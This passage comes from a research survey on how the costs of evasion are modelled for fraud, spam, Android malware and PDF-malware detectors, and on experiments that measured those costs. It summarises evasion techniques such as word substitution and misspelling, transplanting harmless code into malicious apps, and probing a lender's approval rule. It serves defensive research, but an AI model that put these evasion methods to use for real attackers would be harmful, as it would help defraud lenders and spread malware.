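The reported profit at ε = 4,000 is an average over successful attacks, so its rise doesn't establish that the attacker took more money overall. Suppose an attacker gets ten loans of $100,000 and one of $500,000, an average of about $136,000. A defence that stops the ten small loans raises the average to $500,000 but cuts the total from $1.5 million to $500,000. The rise is still consistent with the weakness of a single budget, which gives the most protection to the items worth least.

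Training against a profit-seeker also has a weakness when the attacker can alter the gain. In a further test on the payments, the thief could also change the amount, paying $1 for each dollar added. Every detector trained against a profit-seeker still did better than an undefended one. Training against a less greedy attacker should give stronger protection, but it no longer reliably did so. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to training that assumed a constant gain.

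### Whether a lower bound on costs is enough

An attacker presumably knows their own costs, but the defender has to guess them. Kireev and colleagues argue that a lower bound on those costs is enough. If the assumed cost of every change is no higher than the real one, the modelled attacker can afford every disguise the real attacker can, so a detector that withstands the modelled attacker also withstands the real one.

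The logic is sound, but it depends on two conditions that the claim omits. First, the defender must not underestimate the attacker's budget or gain. In the paper's own results, a detector trained for a budget of 10 gave a high profit to an attacker who spent 1,000. Second, the detector must withstand every disguise within the attacker's budget, which adversarial training does not guarantee.

The larger omission is false positives. Zero is a valid lower bound on any cost, and a detector can withstand an attacker with no costs only by ignoring every feature the attacker can change or by flagging everything. A bound above zero can be just as useless. Suppose the defender of the three-feature filter knows only that removing any feature costs at least $1. At the real prices of $4, $1 and $1, flagging scores of 3 or more stops a spammer who earns $5. But if each removal cost only $1, the spammer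 could remove all three features for $3, so a defender relying on the bound would have to flag all mail, including messages with none of the features.

The payment data show the same pattern on a smaller scale. As the assumed budget rose from zero to $30, TabNet's accuracy on unaltered payments fell from 77 to 66 percent. Blanking out the three changeable features gave 68.5 percent accuracy and made these attacks impossible. Dividing every cost estimate by three has the same effect as tripling the budget. The accuracy figures combine false positives with missed fraud, so they do not show how many honest customers the stricter detector would have blocked.

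Kireev and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion than in the argument about lower bounds. They say their main limitation is that the defender has to estimate the attacker's aim, costs, budget and gains. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2025), a paper from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, reports that its defence reduced performance by 4 to 7 percent when no attack took place, but avoided disastrous losses when one did. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023), which also tests defences against attackers with limited money, acknowledges that in some applications even a small drop in accuracy would cost more than the attacks.

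## From feature values to working emails, files and programs

A cost function c(x, x') gives the attacker's cost of changing one list of feature values, x, into another, x'. But a spammer edits an email and a malware author edits a program, and software then computes the feature values from the result. One edit can change many features, and some combinations of feature values do not correspond to any working email or program. A cost function over features can therefore misstate the attacker's effort even if it assigns the right cost to each individual feature change.

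A formula makes the gap precise. Let z be the original object, φ(z) its feature values, and e(T) the effort of making a sequence of edits T, which turns z into T(z). The lowest cost of presenting the detector with the feature values x' is then

c*(z, x') = min e(T), over all T for which φ(T(z)) = x' and T(z) still does its job.

If no such edits exist, the cost is infinite. Any cost function over features is a guess at c* that can be too high or too low. It also omits information, because c* depends on the object itself as well as its feature values. For example, if a filter records only whether a message contains a price word, a message that gives the price once and one that gives it in every paragraph have the same feature values, but the spammer needs more edits to remove the price from the second.

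### Swapping one feature for another

A spammer can often replace a word with another that does the same job. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) gives the examples of writing "cash" for "money" and misspelling "clearance" as "claerance". Attackers who write malicious scripts can do the same, since many Unix commands have substitutes. A detector that looks for one way of copying a file will miss scripts that use another.

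Lowd and Meek's linear cost treats a swap as two changes, one word removed and one word added. Li and Vorobeychik instead give each feature i a set F_i of features that can stand in for it, and define the cost as

c(x', x^A) = Σ_i min_j a_i · |x'_j − x_i^A|,

where x^A and a_i are the ideal message and the prices from Lowd and Meek's formula. The minimum runs over those features j in F_i whose values have changed. Suppose the ideal message contains "money" but not "cash", each word can replace the other, and both have a price of 1.

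| Edit | Lowd and Meek's cost | Cost with substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| delete "money" | 1 | 1 |
| add "cash" and keep "money" | 1 | 1 |
| replace "money" with "cash" | 2 | 0 |

Only the cost of the swap falls. Setting it to zero is an extreme assumption, because a misspelled word may put some customers off. Li and Vorobeychik later worked with a colleague on filter-evasion experiments with human subjects. In Li and Vorobeychik's simulations on emails from the energy company Enron, substitutes greatly reduced the attacker's costs, and larger sets reduced them further. The attacker therefore has more disguises available within a given budget than a distance cost would predict.

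The stricter version of the three-feature filter, which flags scores of 3 or more, stops the spammer who earns $5 because the cheapest disguise also costs $5. But if the spammer can replace the price word with an unlisted synonym and lose only 10 cents of sales, removing the link and swapping the word costs $4.10. The spammer then evades the filter and keeps 90 cents.

Substitution also complicates feature reduction. Engineers usually drop features that do little to separate malicious from benign inputs, to avoid fitting accidents in the training data. Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of detector on the Enron emails, using between 5 and 1,000 features and keeping the words whose frequency differed most between spam and legitimate mail. They then simulated a spammer's response. The lowest error tended to require more features under attack than without one. This was true of both cost functions,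 but substitution could make the rise in error more dramatic. A spammer can safely replace a word that the filter checks with one that it ignores, so a filter that keeps "money" and drops "cash" lets the spammer write "cash" instead.

A simple remedy is to merge substitutes into one feature that records whether any of them is present, so that swapping one for another doesn't change the feature's value. On the Enron emails, this often worked better than Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg method, but it did relatively badly on a collection of mailing-list messages. One likely drawback is that merging discards evidence, since misspellings such as "claerance" are rarely written by anyone except spammers.

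Li and Vorobeychik's more general remedy builds the spammer's choice into training. The defender picks the weights of a linear filter to minimise the errors on legitimate mail as sent and on spam as the spammer would rewrite it, plus an L1 penalty on the weights. They write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each spammer and each possible rewritten message, one variable is 1 if the spammer chooses that message and 0 if not. Another is 1 if the filter passes the message. Linear constraints ensure that the chosen message costs no more than any other message that passes, and that the spammer sends the original if the chosen one exceeds the budget. The program takes the costs as a table, so it works with any cost function, including one with substitutes.

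The full program is far too large to solve, so Li and Vorobeychik group the spam into 100 clusters and begin with a few rewritten messages. They solve the program, work out the spammers' best replies to the filter it produces, add those replies to the program, and repeat until no new ones appear. The final filters had much lower error under attack than the alternatives on all three datasets. The filters also used more features when the spammer could make more queries. But the spammers in the main comparison could make only 5 or 10 queries, while Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer typically needed at least 10,000.

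Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, report that the program can handle only dozens of features and propose a retraining loop that can handle thousands. The defender trains a detector, lets a simulated attacker disguise the malicious examples, adds the disguised versions to the training data and trains again, stopping when the attacker produces nothing new. The data then include every disguise the simulated attacker would use against the final detector, along with those it used against earlier ones. The total loss on the data is therefore at least as large as the loss from the simulated attack, so reducing the total limits the loss from that attack. The guarantee doesn't extend to a real attacker who finds better disguises. They also found that test error rose as they allowed substitutes to differ by up to three or four letters instead of two.

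### Edits with side effects

In spam filtering, it is usually obvious how to turn a change in the features into a change in the message. With software it often isn't. An attacker may know exactly which feature values would get a program past the detector and still have no program with those values. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe the attacker's task in terms of the problem space, the set of real objects such as apps or PDF files. They list four things a modeller has to specify:

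- **Available transformations:** the edits that the attacker can make. For example, the attacker may be able to add code but not remove any.
- **Preserved semantics:** what the object must still do afterwards. The modeller checks this with a set of tests, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically.
- **Plausibility:** whether a person who inspects the object would take it for an ordinary one.
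- **Robustness to preprocessing:** whether the edit survives automatic cleaning, such as the removal of unused code.

Meeting these conditions usually changes features that the attacker did not mean to change. Adding a call to a library function, for instance, also requires valid parameters and whatever other code the call depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended changes side-effect features, η. If the attacker wanted to move from x to x + δ, the real object ends up at

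φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

Side effects can help or hurt the attacker. In the version of the three-feature filter that subtracts 3 points for "meeting agenda", a message with a link and a subject line in capitals scores 4. The spammer pastes in a paragraph from a genuine newsletter to get the phrase, and expects a score of 1. If the paragraph also contains a price word, the score is 3, and the message only just gets through.

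Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attacker can evade a detector with a real object only if some permitted change in feature values would evade it. A detector that withstands every permitted change is therefore safe from such attacks. They also prove that if the attacker can produce every permitted change exactly, without side effects, then any permitted change that evades the detector is enough for a real attack. Attackers can roughly do this with digital images, where they can set each pixel, but not with programs.

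Both theorems concern whether evasion is possible, not what it costs. The safety result also depends on allowing the attacker enough feature changes. Pierazzi and colleagues mention an earlier study of Android malware that limited the attacker to 20 feature changes. A detector could withstand every attack within that limit and still fail against a single edit that changes 50 features.

The conditions are also disputed. *DroidBreaker* (2026), a paper on attacks against Android malware detectors, accepts that the edited app must work but argues that plausibility and robustness to preprocessing should be optional. It points out that no machine-learning malware detector yet includes the cleaning steps that supposedly neutralise such edits, and that an app may only need to get past the detector, not a human analyst. A modeller who requires all four conditions may therefore assign infinite cost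 to attacks that are already possible.

### Android apps that evade a hardened detector

To test how well the number of changed features measures an attacker's effort, Pierazzi and colleagues collected about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malware. They attacked DREBIN, a linear detector that checks for the presence of items such as permissions and web addresses, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that limits the size of each weight so that an attacker must change more features. Limiting the weights is the defence that follows from assuming an L1 cost.

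Their software transplanted code from harmless apps into malicious ones, adding many features at a time and removing nothing. Every app that the software could process without crashing evaded the detector, whether it was DREBIN or Sec-SVM. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds in most cases and never more than about 33 minutes.

Evading Sec-SVM required more feature changes than evading DREBIN, but the finished apps differed little in their overall statistics, and most were within the normal range for harmless apps. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring effort by the size of the feature change overstates how robust Sec-SVM is. Hardening increased the number of features the attacker had to change, but that number was not what limited the attacker.

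The experiment gave the attacker some advantages. The software knew the detector's features and weights, and the success rate excludes apps on which the software crashed. Pierazzi and colleagues designed the edits to preserve the malicious behaviour and confirmed that the apps installed and started, but they could not test every path through each app. The running times also exclude the time spent developing the software and collecting the harmless code. Samsinger and colleagues' term for these is initial costs, which an attacker could spread over thousands of apps. Transplanting code has since become common in research, and *REPLICANT* (2026) describes it as the most established way to satisfy the constraints on real Android attacks.

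Pierazzi and colleagues also point out that an attacker could do the reverse and put malicious code into a harmless app. The monotonic detectors of Incer and colleagues stop an attacker from disguising a flagged program by adding to it, but a harmless app starts with a low score, and a small malicious addition might not raise it enough for the app to be flagged. Pierazzi and colleagues left testing this for future work. The cost c(x, x') doesn't cover this attack because it is defined for an attacker who starts from the malicious program.

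### Features the attacker has to keep

An attacker cannot make some feature changes because they would break the attack. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, studied this in malicious PDF files, which often carry a script that runs when someone opens the document. A conserved feature is one that the attacker cannot change on its own without breaking the malicious function.

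The experiments covered four detectors of malicious PDF files. SL2013 and Hidost classify a file by how its parts connect, and two versions of PDFRate classify it by its content and metadata. One version of PDFRate uses measured values, while the other records only whether each feature is present. The attacker was EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of real PDF files, then opens the results in an isolated test environment to check that they still behave maliciously.

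Tong and colleagues hardened the detectors by retraining them on simulated evasion attempts. In the ordinary version, the simulated attacker changed feature values directly, at a squared L2 cost. In another version, the cost was the same but the attacker could not change the conserved features. As a benchmark, they also retrained the detectors on files that EvadeML had modified. The table shows how many of 100 malicious test files EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

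| Detector | No hardening | Hardened on feature changes | Same, with conserved features fixed | Hardened on real modified files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, measured values | 2 | 100 | not applicable | 96 |
| PDFRate, present or absent | 100 | 100 | 100 | no retraining needed |

The plain distance cost worked for PDFRate but left SL2013 and Hidost vulnerable to evasion. Holding the conserved features fixed made up most of the difference for SL2013 and all of it for Hidost, although only 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features and 7 of Hidost's 961 were conserved. It also reduced the loss of accuracy that hardening caused on unmodified files, mainly at low false positive rates.

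Ordinary statistics won't find these features. When Tong and colleagues trained a detector to choose the 8 most useful of SL2013's features, only 3 of the 8 were conserved. Many features that separate malicious from harmless files well, such as a missing author name, reflect an attacker's laziness and are very easy to change. Expert judgement was also unreliable. When only the features involving JavaScript, the usual scripting language in PDF files, were held fixed, SL2013 got a perfect score but Hidost scored 53.

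Conserved features are not sufficient on their own. A detector that used only SL2013's eight conserved features stopped every EvadeML file but performed poorly at low false positive rates. Other attacks could also evade them. One put malicious scripts into harmless PDF files, at places in the file structure that SL2013 and Hidost do not record. Another exploited a flaw in the software that computes PDFRate's features, and every file it produced evaded a detector that relied only on conserved features. In both cases the attacker had to keep the malicious script but could change or remove the features that recorded it.

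Detectors hardened on simulated feature changes held up much better against that flaw. The present-or-absent version of PDFRate caught 98 percent of the files when Tong and colleagues had fixed the conserved features in training, and all of them when they had not. By contrast, the detectors hardened on EvadeML's files in most cases caught none of the files from an attack that only added features. Training on real objects teaches a detector about one attacker's methods, while a feature-level cost, despite its faults, covers many methods at once. The evidence comes from one file format and one way of hardening, and Tong and colleagues defined conserved features only for yes-or-no features.

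### Costs that are too high and costs that are too low

Feature-level costs can therefore be wrong in both directions:

| Change | Feature-level cost | What the attacker faces |
|---|---|---|
| replace "money" with "cash" | two changes | one easy edit |
| add 50 harmless features to an app | 50 changes | software that usually needs under 100 seconds |
| hide a malicious script in a harmless PDF | many changes to a malicious PDF | one insertion |
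| remove the script that carries out the attack | one change | impossible without another way to attack |
| add one library call and change nothing else | one change | usually impossible, because the call needs other code |

The costs in the upper three rows are too high. A defender who believes them expects attackers to give up when they won't, and may harden the detector in a way that adds little real effort for the attacker, as with Sec-SVM. This mistake is easy to make in malware detection because, as Gimenez and colleagues note, an attacker can change almost any feature of an unexecuted program by bloating it with useless sections or system calls.

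In the other two rows the costs are too low, so the model predicts disguises that nobody can build. Kireev and colleagues argue that a lower bound on costs is enough, in which case this error would only add false positives. Tong and colleagues' results contradict that for detectors hardened by retraining, which may not withstand every disguise the model allows. Raising the cost of 8 features to infinity made SL2013 more robust, increasing the number of files it stopped from 62 to 87. A likely reason is that the simulated attacker kept deleting evidence that real attackers must keep, so the detector learned to rely on other evidence that real attackers can change.

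Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, also found that results depend on the application. Hardening on unrealistic examples protected a detector of botnet traffic (the communications of hijacked computers) against realistic attacks, but brought little or no benefit for text and malware. Adding more unrealistic examples did not help. For malware, the unrealistic examples changed the features in different directions from the realistic attacks and by much smaller amounts.

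Engineers keep using unrealistic examples largely because they are quick to make. In the malware tests, an unrealistic example took 0.002 seconds to generate and a real modified file took 45 seconds, about 22,650 times as long. For text, the ratio was only about 4 or 5.

Testing on real objects also doesn't remove the need for a cost function. Dyrmishi and colleagues model the attacker as minimising the number of edits, which handles bundled changes correctly but gives every edit the same cost. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition for Android malware detectors with one track for changed feature values and another for modified apps. The organisers limited the attacker to 100 changed features in both tracks, so even the track with real apps measured effort by the number of changed features, which Pierazzi and colleagues had found misleading.

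## What evasion costs real people

Modellers set most of the costs in these models by judgement. *Strategic Feature Selection* (2026) acknowledges that manipulation costs are hard to estimate precisely in practice. Spammers and fraudsters have no reason to disclose their costs, so researchers have mostly studied stand-ins for them.

### Volunteers against a spam filter

Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, paid 265 people to act as spammers, because they could not have found enough real ones. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant did one or two tasks, for a total of 482. In each task, the participant had twenty tries to rewrite one of ten spam or phishing emails so that it got past a filter but stayed close to the original. The first five tries were practice.

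The filter was a naive Bayes classifier that looked at 500 words and labelled about 91 percent of messages correctly in tests on public mail. The volunteers did not know which words it used. After each try they learned whether the filter had blocked the message and, if not, how many points it scored. A blocked message scored zero, and a delivered one scored

100 · e^(−1.5c),

where c is the cost of the changes. Each task paid $1 plus 4 cents for every point of the volunteer's best score. A delivered message with c = 0.5 scored 47 and paid $2.89, while one with c = 2 scored 5 and paid $1.20.

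Ke and colleagues set the cost of changing a message themselves. For each task, software randomly picked one of two cost functions. One counted every changed word, and the other was Li and Vorobeychik's substitution cost, which treated synonyms and one- or two-letter respellings as free. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when the cost is set for them, but not what a change costs a spammer. It also can't show when an attacker would give up, because even a heavily rewritten message earned more than a blocked one.

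Some volunteers faced a noisy filter that gave the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. The table shows average scores, which Ke and colleagues rescaled to run from 10 to 100 because some tasks were much harder than others.

| Filter | Every changed word counts | Substitutes are free | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| without noise | 24.02 | 30.06 | 26.87 |
| with noise | 19.98 | 20.58 | 20.29 |

Free substitution raised scores by 25 percent against the reliable filter. Against the noisy one, the difference was 3 percent, which could easily be chance. An attacker who knew the filter's words and the scoring rule could have replaced the incriminating words with misspellings without penalty. The volunteers, who knew neither, gained about six points.

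### How the volunteers went about it

The reliable filter blocked 77 percent of all attempts and the noisy one 82 percent. With both filters, the share of blocked messages fell with practice. But the scores of delivered messages hardly improved, so the volunteers learned to evade the filters but not to do so at a lower cost. In most of the models, the attacker does both at once.

The volunteers' way of searching may explain this. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer changes one or two features at a time, which reveals what each one does. The volunteers made nearly 48 word edits per try, often adding words equal to more than 40 percent of the previous version and deleting about 20 percent. After so many changes at once, a volunteer could hardly tell which word had made the difference.

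False answers from the filter made the search harder still. In the noisy tasks, a false answer on one try multiplied the odds of a block on the next by more than 20, and each earlier false answer multiplied them by about 1.5. Since the filter blocked most tries, most of its false answers would have reported a failed disguise as a success. With the noisy filter, volunteers also made slightly fewer edits per try, about 46, and 47 percent of those edits were substitutions, compared with 52 percent otherwise.

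For anyone writing a cost function, the most useful result is the kind of substitutions people made. Synonyms made up less than 3 percent of all edits, and changes of one or two letters more than 45 percent. Some of the letter changes were probably coincidental, because many short words differ by only a letter or two. However, more than 22 percent of the two-letter changes produced something that is not in a dictionary, which suggests deliberate misspelling. These volunteers therefore rarely used synonyms as the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model does. Real spammers might use them more, since a misspelled advertisement may sell less, and the volunteers' pay did not depend on sales.

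The volunteers' effort also varied with their recent results. After a try that scored better than the one before, they spent longer on the next and got a higher score. After several blocked messages in a row, they spent less time, although the reward for getting through had not changed.

Emails differed in how many of their words the filter checked. In Ke and colleagues' regression on the noisy tasks, checking another 10 percent of an email's words roughly doubled the odds of a block. This agrees with Li and Vorobeychik's simulations, in which filters under attack tended to need more features. But there were only ten emails, and they may have differed in other ways.

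Ke and colleagues also built a simulated evader that uses a person's last two tries, the feedback and some demographic details to predict whether that person will change each word. It doesn't minimise a cost. Its average scores were 29.94 against the reliable filter and 20.75 against the noisy one, close to the volunteers' 26.87 and 20.29. They fitted the model to the same experiment, so the match doesn't show that it would predict how other people behave or how people respond to other filters.

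The pay gives a rough price for this labour. A task of twenty tries paid between $1 and $5, and 23 percent of tries got through. That is between four and five delivered versions per task on average, so each one cost between about 22 cents and $1.09 in wages. A spammer who sent one version to thousands of people would pay almost nothing per message. Evading a commercial filter would presumably take more tries.

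### Paying people to change their phone habits

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) describe an experiment that measured the costs of evasion. The setting was digital credit, in which an app analyses how people use their phones to decide whether to give them a small loan. At the time, 27 percent of Kenyan adults owed money on such a loan. Borrowers who learn which phone habits raise their credit limit have a reason to change them.

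Björkegren and colleagues built an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls, texts and battery charges. They had 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi install it. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people directly for changing their behaviour.

In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment without having to do anything. In other weeks, the app offered each participant a random payment for one behaviour, for example 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent after 6 pm. Under some offers, participants lost money for each text or call. Participants had to opt in before they saw the week's offer, so the offer could not affect who took part. Björkegren and colleagues also held focus groups to find the easiest ways of changing each behaviour, and discussed possible methods with every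 participant.

To turn the responses into costs, they assumed that moving behaviour j by d_j units away from its natural level costs

½ · c_j · d_j²,

and that the costs of different behaviours add up. This is a squared distance with a separate weight for each feature. If an offer pays β_j per unit, a person continues until one more unit costs as much as it pays, which gives

d_j = β_j / c_j.

Researchers can therefore calculate c_j by making a random offer and measuring the change that follows. If a payment of 1 cent per text leads people to send 29 more texts a week, c_j is 1/29, or about 0.035.

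The newest estimates are in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a revision of the same paper. The last column applies the formula to ten more units in a week.

| Behaviour | Estimated c (cents) | Cost of ten more |
|---|---|---|
| text sent | 0.035 | 2 cents |
| text received | 0.037 | 2 cents |
| call made | 0.48 | 24 cents |
| call received | 1.11 | 56 cents |
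| call with someone not in the contact list | 1.93 | 97 cents |
| different person texted | 5.45 | $2.73 |
| time the phone is plugged in to charge | 9.39 | $4.70 |

The estimates in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of almost 270. A model with a plain squared distance would give all seven features the same cost per unit, although rescaling the features could bring it closer to the estimates. Calls are much harder to fake than texts, and incoming calls are harder to fake than outgoing ones. Received texts are about as easy to fake as sent ones, perhaps because friends reply.

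Summary features are harder to change than simple counts. The estimate for adding one second to the average evening call is nearly 20,000, and the estimates for the behaviours hardest to change run into the billions. Taken literally, the estimates imply that spending one more percentage point of the week (about an hour and forty minutes) within half a kilometre of the research centre would cost a participant about $920 million.

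An estimate that high can't reflect the value of anyone's time. It is a payment divided by people's response to it, so it becomes enormous when they hardly respond. Björkegren and colleagues also shrank the estimated ease of manipulation towards zero to avoid reading too much into limited data, which pushes the estimated costs up further. Such figures mean that the offers had no measurable effect, but they don't establish that the feature would be hard to manipulate for someone with more at stake.

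### Limits of the measured costs

The estimates rest on little data for anything beyond single features. Changing one behaviour can make another easier or harder to change, but the estimates of these interactions were so noisy that Björkegren and colleagues set them all to zero. The 2020 results include weak evidence that people whom the app paid for unanswered outgoing calls also sent more texts. The measured costs therefore leave out shared effort, which is also one of the main things missing from additive costs.

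The app also capped payments at 1,000 shillings a week, and before October 2019 the cap was usually 250. Someone whose normal phone use already earned the maximum had no reason to do more, which would make the behaviour look costlier to change than it is.

In the 2020 estimates, the person at the 90th percentile found gaming 2.5 times easier than the person at the 10th. Participants who said they had advanced technical skills found it only about 10 percent easier than the rest, so asking about skills would identify few of the good manipulators. For a detector facing criminals, this variation between people matters more than the average, because the people who find evasion easiest are the most likely to attempt it.

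The participants were ordinary phone users who acted openly and risked nothing if the app caught them. A fraudster may have scripts, helpers and spare phones, and may also have to hide. The experiment therefore measures only the effort of changing a habit in a given week.

### Guessing the costs

Random payments are expensive, and a bank can't run such an experiment on fraudsters. Björkegren and colleagues therefore tested two cheaper methods.

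For the 2020 paper, 177 people predicted how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for a given payment. The group included PhDs from several fields, research assistants, staff of the research centre and American Mechanical Turk workers. The costs implied by their predictions correlated with the measured costs at 0.75 but were generally too low.

The other method was a survey with hypothetical questions about payments. The 2026 appendix compares its results with the measured costs:

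| Behaviour | Measured cost | Cost from survey |
|---|---|---|
| texts sent | 0.035 | 3.8 |
| texts received | 0.037 | 5.6 |
| calls made | 0.48 | 5.4 |
| unanswered calls made | 1.91 | 5.4 |
| calls with people not in the contact list | 1.93 | 5.9 |
| texts received on the busiest day | 3.47 | 5.2 |

The survey costs are too high in every row, and more than a hundred times too high for texts. They also vary far too little across the six behaviours, by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 100 for the measured costs. The weights of 1, 2 and 4 that Chen and colleagues gave to their judgements about Twitter spam might understate real differences in the same way, though nobody tested this by paying spammers.

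A rule that used the survey costs was still predicted to do fairly well. Björkegren and colleagues calculated how far each rule's payments would be from the correct amounts if participants knew the rule and responded as the measured costs predict. For rules that pay people according to their predicted income, the typical error was $3.88 for a standard rule, $3.64 with the survey costs and $3.59 with the measured costs. The survey costs gave about four-fifths of the improvement that the measured costs gave. For rules that predict intelligence, the errors hardly differed. These are model predictions, since the experiment never used a rule based on the survey.

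### A rule built on measured costs

In the last phase, Björkegren and colleagues used the costs to design rules and tested them on participants. The app might, for example, offer someone up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted from their phone use that they had a high income. Other offers rewarded people for appearing intelligent or active on the phone. A standard method chose the weights for one set of rules from behaviour recorded in control weeks. The weights in the other set, called strategy-robust, also accounted for how people were expected to respond to the rules.

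The 2020 rules for income show what the measured costs changed.

| Feature | Standard rule (cents per unit) | Robust rule (cents per unit) |
|---|---|---|
| calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
| evening texts | 0 | −0.121 |

People with higher incomes made more calls and sent fewer texts. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, which are costly to fake, and removed almost three-quarters of the weight on sent texts, which cost very little to change.

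Some participants saw the rule and a calculator that showed how much different behaviour would earn them. Others knew only what the app was meant to guess. The table gives the typical error of the payments in dollars, averaged over the rules for income, intelligence and phone activity.

| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| no incentive to manipulate | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| participants know only the goal | 4.00 | 3.80 |
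| participants see the rule | 4.93 | 4.31 |

When participants saw the rule, the robust rule's error was about 13 percent lower than the standard rule's. On unmanipulated behaviour, the robust rule did slightly worse. In their 2025 revision, Björkegren and colleagues report that disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23 percent (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and the robust rule's by 9.3 percent (standard error 4.2 points).

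The two rules were crude to begin with. A three-feature rule explained less than 2 percent of the variation in income, and the typical error was larger than the average payment of about $3. The groups that saw a rule were small, with 252 person-weeks for the standard rules and 216 for the robust ones. The experiment supports the view that a defender who knows the costs can reduce manipulation, but it provides little evidence about how much a good detector would gain.

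Knowing the rule also seems to have mattered. People who knew only that the app rewarded high earners made fewer calls and sent more texts, and both changes were in the wrong direction. Those who saw the rule changed their behavior in the right directions. None of these changes was large enough to rule out chance, but the pattern fits the volunteers' struggle with the spam filter. A cost function predicts what someone will do once they know what the detector measures, and finding that out is a separate cost.

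### A fraudster with 30 SIM cards

Learning how a classifier makes decisions can take an attacker a lot of work. Björkegren and colleagues retell a 2015 Bloomberg story about a man who studied a digital lender's approval patterns for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate different sets of data. Once he had worked out how the lender made its decisions, he took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

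Almost all his effort went into learning the rule. In Samsinger and colleagues' terms, the SIM cards and the months of work were initial costs, and each additional loan cost him little. A model that adds up the cost of each fake call and text would miss most of his costs and also misjudge his gain. The 2025 revision puts a typical digital loan in Kenya at $4.80, and at that size $30,000 would be more than 6,000 loans. Someone with that much to gain can justify changes that no participant in the experiment would have made for a few dollars.

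The papers also cite evidence from government programmes, where people often change what officials record instead of what they do. In Indonesia, Banerjee and colleagues found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16 percent in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer. Not mentioning a television is much easier than giving it away. In Colombia, Camacho and Conover found that after local officials learned the formula for social programme eligibility, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

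A self-reported feature needs a different cost from one that a machine records, because the main cost of changing a self-reported answer is the risk of being found out. A person can deny owning a television without giving it up, so a modeller who sets the cost of that change at the television's resale value would badly overestimate it.

Enforcement can also reduce the cost of evasion, because each inspection gives the person inspected information about the rule. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found that stricter enforcement of a Chilean ban on selling an endangered fish could lead vendors to learn how the inspections worked and evade them more effectively.

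### Whether real attackers optimise

The best-response formula assumes that the attacker finds the most profitable disguise. If the attacker knows the detector, the quickest way to find that disguise is often to compute the gradient, which shows how much a small change in each feature changes the detector's score. Many published attacks use the gradient this way. For a linear detector, the gradient is the list of weights.

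Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) that this research is out of touch with practice. They present three case studies, done with the help of large companies, and review recent papers from leading conferences. They draw on evidence including 100 phishing pages that evaded detection and the entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), their general finding was that they could not identify any attacker who computes gradients.

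*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion, citing Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. It adds that real attackers can't see a deployed detector's gradients and that outsiders are not supposed to be able to query such detectors. On this view, the most practical attacks are simple blind changes that need no knowledge of the detector.

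Reported cases of real attacks can also be misleading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) re-examined published examples, mostly from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. In some, academics had attacked real systems without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal.

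This evidence is weaker than it may look. An email or program rarely shows how its author arrived at it, so a successful attacker who computed gradients might leave no sign of it. An attacker also doesn't need gradients to find a low-cost disguise, since Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer found one by trial and error. The lack of evidence that attackers use gradients therefore counts against models in which the attacker sees the whole detector, and only indirectly against models in which the attacker cares about cost.

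The volunteers in Ke and colleagues' study are better evidence on that second point. They had money at stake and immediate feedback, and their delivered messages still got no closer to the originals with practice. But they had only twenty tries and a few dollars to gain, while the lender's fraudster spent months on the problem.

For an attacker who makes blind changes and can't be sure a disguise will work, Samsinger and colleagues' break-even condition fits better than the best-response formula. A defender trying to predict the next attack may learn more from the cost of an attempt than from the cost of the ideal disguise.

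### Prices and automation

When attackers can buy what they need, researchers can use its market price instead of estimating the cost. Kireev and colleagues used a darknet price for a payment card of a different type, and the fraudster could presumably have bought his SIM cards in a shop. The market price is an upper limit on the cost for anyone with access to the market, and attackers who can make the item themselves may spend much less.

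Market prices also rarely apply to single features. Someone who buys an old social media account gets its age, followers and posting history together, so there is no separate price for each.

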